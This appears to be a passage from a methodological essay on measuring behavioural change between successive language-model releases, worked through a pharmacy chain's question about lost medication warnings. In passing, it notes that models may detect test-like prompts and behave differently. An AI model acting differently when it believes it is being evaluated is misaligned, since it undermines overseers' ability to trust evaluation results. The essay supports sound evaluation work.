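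A multiverse analysis can't correct an error that every branch shares. In August 2026, Fengming Liu reported that conservative Reddit users, unlike progressive ones, began to write more alike after ChatGPT's release. The result held up under five statistical methods, but all five used the same embedding measure, which varied with comment length. In November, Liu repeated the analyses on all six million comments with a better measure and withdrew the finding in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026).

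The corrected difference between the two groups was 0.04 standard deviations when Liu fitted a separate earlier trend to each group, and about −2.6 when he fitted one shared trend. Liu concludes that the data can't identify a difference. He also tried more than two thousand other dates as the turning point, and the difference at ChatGPT's release ranked only at the 60th percentile. Analysts tracking model versions could check a claimed jump the same way if they had enough measurements from dates when nothing happened.

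### Deciding in advance

Preregistration means writing down the plan for data collection and analysis before seeing the results. It removes the freedom Gelman and Loken describe, because the analyst can no longer adapt the test to the data. It also works well with a multiverse analysis. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering every combination of model and prompt and then reporting all of them, so that nobody can choose which to report after seeing the results.

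The main objection to preregistration is that researchers learn by looking at the data. Gelman and Loken say they could never have formulated their own most important hypotheses in advance, and that preregistration means little for public data they already know well. The objection also applies to version tracking, because researchers can't preregister a hypothesis about a behaviour no one has noticed yet, and finding unexpected changes is one of the main reasons to use embeddings.

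The usual remedy is to explore freely, label the result as exploratory and then test it on new data with a fixed plan. Gelman and Loken cite a team that did this with a striking finding about political attitudes and perception. The repeat had an estimated 99% chance of detecting the effect, but found no significant effect (p = 0.59). Simmons and colleagues add that the second study should repeat the first exactly. An analyst who changes the encoder, the prompts and the reference version for the second study has as much freedom to choose a favourable analysis as in the first.

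As long as the developer still offers both versions, an analyst can explore one set of answers, settle on an analysis and collect a new set to run it on in the same week. Once the developer has shut down the older version, the only substitute for new data is to set aside some of the saved answers before exploring the rest.

Registration protects against chance findings but not against a biased measure. If *Reading the Grain* had registered the 13 topic leads and tested them on five more notebooks, Opus 4.6 would very probably have led again, because its entries would still have been the longest. The difference between 0.849 and 0.573 would probably have recurred too.

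## What a sound study of successive releases requires

A study can serve all three views of embeddings, because its stored answers can be used to plot positions on a map, test for change and measure the rates of named behaviours. Suppose a pharmacy chain uses a language model to answer customers' questions about medicines, and wants to know whether the developer's newly announced release gives fewer warnings.

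### The question and the smallest change that matters

Before sending any prompts, the analyst writes down the behaviour, the two versions and the smallest change that would affect the decision. For example, the chain might refuse to switch if one answer in ten lost its warning. Without that threshold, the study can only show whether the versions differ, and with enough answers a test will nearly always detect some difference.

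To look for lost warnings with embeddings, the analyst has to express the change as a distance. One way is to take 50 answers from the old version, delete the warnings by hand, and embed both copies of each answer. The average difference between the copies gives an axis. If that difference has length 0.20, an answer that loses its warning moves 0.20 along the axis on average. If one answer in ten loses its warning, the average embedding of all the answers moves by 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02.

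Sampling errors in a position along an axis average out to zero, unlike errors in a distance. The analyst should fix the axis before seeing the new version's answers. A fixed axis misses changes in other directions. If the true displacement is at 60° to the axis, for example, the shift measured along it is only half the displacement's length. A permutation test on the full vectors can detect changes that the axis misses.

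### Prompts from real use

The best prompts are a random sample of the questions customers have asked, with personal details removed. The results then apply to those customers, and the model is less likely to treat the prompts as a test. Two language models used as judges gave Kaplan's specially written questions an average of 6 out of 7 for how likely they were to come from a test.

Rare but dangerous questions, such as those about overdoses, need their own larger sample and a separate result. Including some questions unrelated to the behaviour also helps. Cen and colleagues added 32 questions from standard benchmarks to their election survey. If answers to the pharmacy's questions about opening hours shift as much as answers to its questions about medicines, the new version has probably changed its general style.

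Both versions should answer the same prompts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows how much this helps on HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems. If a model solves about half of them, its score has to differ from another model's by about 11 percentage points to be significant when the analyst compares only overall scores. Comparing the models problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each problem reduces it to between 2 and 4.

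Before looking at any answers, the analyst should set aside some prompts, perhaps a third, for testing anything unexpected that turns up in the rest.

### How many prompts and how many answers

For each prompt, the analyst averages the r answers from each version, finds their positions along the axis and subtracts the old from the new. These differences vary from prompt to prompt for two reasons. The true shift is larger on some prompts than on others, with a standard deviation τ. Each version's answers also vary at random, with a standard deviation σ for a single answer, which adds σ²/r for each version. The variance of a prompt's difference is therefore

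τ² + 2σ²/r

With m prompts, the standard error of the average shift is the square root of this variance divided by m. A design has 80% power when the target shift, δ, is 2.8 standard errors, which gives

m = 2.8² × (τ² + 2σ²/r) / δ²

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the same formula for test scores. The formula applies here too because the axis reduces each answer to a single number. The table uses τ = 0.06, σ = 0.12 and δ = 0.02.

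| Answers per prompt | Variance of a prompt's difference | Prompts needed | Answers per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0324 | 635 | 635 |
| 2 | 0.0180 | 353 | 706 |
| 5 | 0.0094 | 183 | 915 |
| 10 | 0.0065 | 127 | 1,270 |

A new prompt helps average out both the variation between prompts and the variation between answers to the same prompt, but another answer to an old prompt reduces only the second. Even with unlimited answers per prompt, the study would need 71 prompts. Collecting one answer per prompt requires the fewest answers in total, but it gives no way to estimate σ or do a null run. Collecting two per prompt allows both and requires 11% more answers in total.

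When prompts are expensive, it is better to collect more answers per prompt. If preparing a prompt costs as much as c answers, the total cost is lowest when r is about (σ/τ) × √c. Here σ/τ is 2, so two answers per prompt are best when a prompt costs the same as one answer. If a pharmacist has to check every prompt, and that costs as much as 25 answers, ten are best.

A company that uses a model for only 40 standard prompts can leave out τ², because those prompts are not a sample of anything larger. About 14 answers to each prompt would then be enough. If the 40 prompts instead represent a wider range of questions, no number of answers per prompt would be enough, because the smallest detectable shift can't fall below 2.8 × 0.06/√40 = 0.027.

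σ and τ should come from a pilot or an earlier pair of releases, with several answers to each prompt. Wang measured similar quantities for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that random variation in the answers usually contributed more noise than differences between questions did. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, the standard error due to the answers was typically more than twice the one due to the questions. The same ratio is 2.8 in the table's one-answer design, but Wang's data are all correctness scores, so it may be different for embeddings. If τ were 0.12 instead of 0.06, a design with two answers per prompt would require 564 prompts.

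Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce σ. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero, it gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the random variation in its answers but triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, which repeated answers can't reduce. At a lower temperature, the model may also behave differently from the one customers use.

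### Collecting the answers

The analyst sends the prompts to both versions in the same session and in random order, starting a new conversation for each prompt. If the old version answered in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, a server fault that afternoon would look like a difference between the versions. Mixing the requests spreads a general fault across both versions, but it doesn't help if the fault affects only one, so the analyst should repeat part of the study on another day.

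Both versions need the same system prompt, temperature, reasoning setting and token limit. Even then, one version may run out of tokens more often. The original Qwen model in Kaplan's study almost never used up its 8,000 tokens before answering, but the version trained on correct medical advice did so at least once on 30% of the questions. He discarded those attempts and asked again, which probably hid some of the change. In a separate experiment that stopped the reasoning after 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, the self-interest score fell by 4.4 points at the 75% dose, rather than 1.2. Analysts should count unfinished answers and report them separately.

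The analyst should save the full text of every answer, along with the prompt, the settings, the time and any version code the developer returns. An analyst who keeps only the vectors can't re-embed the answers with another encoder or score them for a behaviour that someone thinks of later.

### Embedding, scoring and checking

The analyst should use an encoder that can be downloaded and kept, because developers withdraw embedding models, sometimes with confusing announcements. *Deprecation notice*, a 2026 list of OpenAI shutdowns posted on the company's forum, opens with a correction that the encoder text-embedding-3-small is not being deprecated. Repeating the analysis with a different kind of method, such as word frequencies, helps show whether a result depends on the encoder.

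The analyst should also count the warnings directly, with people labelling a sample of answers from each version to check the automatic scorer. For this question, counting takes fewer prompts than using the axis. If half of the old version's answers contain a warning, detecting a fall to 40% by counting takes at most about 384 prompts with one answer each, assuming the labels are accurate and the versions tend to warn on the same prompts. Detecting the same fall with the axis takes 635, because an answer's position also depends on its length, wording and subject. Embeddings are still useful for changes the chain did not think to count.

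Two checks use mostly the same data. The first is a null run, which compares each version's two sets of answers with each other, with some answers repeated on another day. The second tests whether the axis detects a change of known size. The analyst tells the old version to leave out warnings and substitutes these answers for a random 10% of its normal ones. The average should move by about 0.02 along the axis. If it moves much less, the axis built from hand-edited answers does not work well on answers the model writes itself.

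### Resampling by prompt

To get an interval for the average shift, the analyst resamples whole prompts, as Kaplan did with whole questions. Each resample includes both the differences between prompts and the randomness of the answers, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate τ and σ separately.

A common mistake is to treat the prompts as fixed and calculate the standard error only from the variation between repeated answers. For each number of prompts in the table, the true standard error is about 0.0071. The mistaken calculation gives 0.0064 with two answers per prompt and 0.0048 with ten. With 77 prompts and 100 answers to each, it gives 0.0019, so a study that relies mostly on repeated answers will seem far more precise than it is.

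Published results contain the same error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests AI agents on 89 command-line tasks. The leaderboard's intervals reflect only the variation between repeated attempts at the same tasks, and they separate 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. None remained separate once the reanalysis also allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agent.

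When prompts come in groups, such as several rewordings of one question, the analyst has to resample whole groups. Miller compared standard errors with and without a correction for grouping, using Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. The corrected errors were three times as large, so the test was about as precise as one with a ninth as many independent questions. The Python library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole groups and calculates sample sizes for comparing two rates.

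Resampling prompts doesn't account for uncertainty from the choice of judge or encoder. In Messing's safety and ideology examples, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included this uncertainty. More data made the problem worse by narrowing the intervals around one judge's own average. With 2,000 matches from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, 95% intervals based on one judge and one wording contained the right value only 78% of the time.

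In his analysis of a safety benchmark, Messing attributes 44% of the variance to overall differences between judges, which would largely cancel in a comparison of versions. He acknowledges that his method doesn't measure how differently a judge treats the two versions. Until someone measures this, it is safer to report results separately for each judge and encoder than to give a single interval meant to cover them all.

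### When the old version disappears

The design requires both versions to be available at the same time, but that period can be short. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, after which requests to the model fail. On 23 November 2026 it gave notice for Claude Opus 4.5, with a tentative retirement date of 22 January 2027. Anyone who wants to repeat the notebook comparison of Opus 4.5 to 4.8 therefore has about two months from that notice to collect new notebooks from all four. Anthropic also warns that models are likely to be less reliable during the notice period, so it is better to collect answers earlier. Amazon and Google set their own schedules for the Claude models they serve and may keep a version longer, but switching platforms could itself affect the answers.

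OpenAI's *Deprecations* also sets minimum notice periods, with an exception for safety or compliance concerns. The company switched off old versions of GPT-4 and o1 for developers on 23 October 2026, as Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era*.

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Keeping the weights makes later access possible but doesn't provide it, because the cost of serving models rises roughly in proportion to their number. Claude Opus 3 is an exception. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still choose the model after its retirement in January 2026, and developers can apply for access. The company has not promised the same for other models.

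Developers retire old versions, so a long series has to include some that no one can query any more. Stored answers help because, if the encoder changes, the analyst can embed them all again and compare the versions in the new space. But they can't show how a retired version would have responded to a new prompt, and comparing them with new answers mixes the change in the model with any change in how the analyst or developer ran the queries.

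Overlapping versions help with the second problem. Suppose the analyst compares A with B in March, and B with C in September, after A has retired. The shift from A to C is then the sum of the two shifts. If something changed between March and September that moved every version's answers equally, it cancels, because each comparison took place within one session. (This works for shifts along an axis and for whole displacements, but not for distances.)

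The linked estimate is noisier because it includes two separate measurements of B. With 353 prompts and two answers to each, the standard error rises from 0.0071 for a direct comparison to 0.0096. If τ for the whole change is still 0.06, the standard error would reach about 0.015 over five links. The analyst can first compare B's answers in March with its answers in September. If they differ no more than answers in a null run, comparing A's stored answers directly with C's new ones is reasonable and more precise.

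An analyst can keep an open-weight model and query it in every round as a permanent reference. This would reveal accidental changes in the prompts, the encoder or the analyst's code, but not a change in how a developer serves its closed models.

### Costs and what a small team can drop

The main comparison in the example needs 1,412 answers. Two further runs, each with one answer per prompt, bring the total to 2,118. One repeats a version on another day, and the other, for the known dose, collects answers without warnings. At 500 tokens per answer and an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, the total cost is about $21. Long reasoning could multiply that by ten or more, but people's time would probably still cost more. Labelling 200 answers from each version at a minute each takes nearly seven hours, and someone also has to choose the prompts and edit the answers for the axis.

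A small team could use 200 prompts with two answers to each. This would raise the smallest detectable shift from 0.020 to 0.027, which is equivalent to about 13% of answers losing their warnings instead of 10%. The team could also use a known dose at only one strength and leave out the two-dimensional plots. A few judges are enough. On Messing's safety benchmark, using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Running every combination he tried cut it by only another 5% at 120 times the cost.

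A team that cares about only one behaviour can skip the embeddings and label the answers by hand. It should still query the versions side by side, collect two answers per prompt and save the text, because it can compute embeddings from saved text later but can't query a model that has been retired.

### The evidence each claim needs

The table applies to claims about ordinary use, so it assumes that the prompts are a fair sample of that use and that both versions ran with the same settings.

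| Claim | Minimum evidence | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The answers changed | A significant permutation test on answers collected side by side, with null runs on more than one day that show no similar shift | A distance greater than zero, or separate clusters on a plot |
| They changed this much | A noise-corrected distance or a shift along a fixed axis, with an interval from resampling prompts and a known dose to show what the number means | A raw distance, or an interval based only on repeated answers |
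| They did not change enough to matter | A 90% interval that lies entirely within a tolerance chosen in advance | A test that finds no significant difference |
| They changed in this direction | A shift along an axis chosen before seeing the new version, and a matching change in a named behaviour, checked against human labels from both versions | An axis fitted to the same answers, or an angle between two updates that share a sample |
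| They are trending | Seven or more releases that all move the same way on a trait chosen in advance, or a shorter series with outside support, such as a documented change in training or five correct predictions in a row | A straight-looking path through four or five releases, however many answers each one gave |
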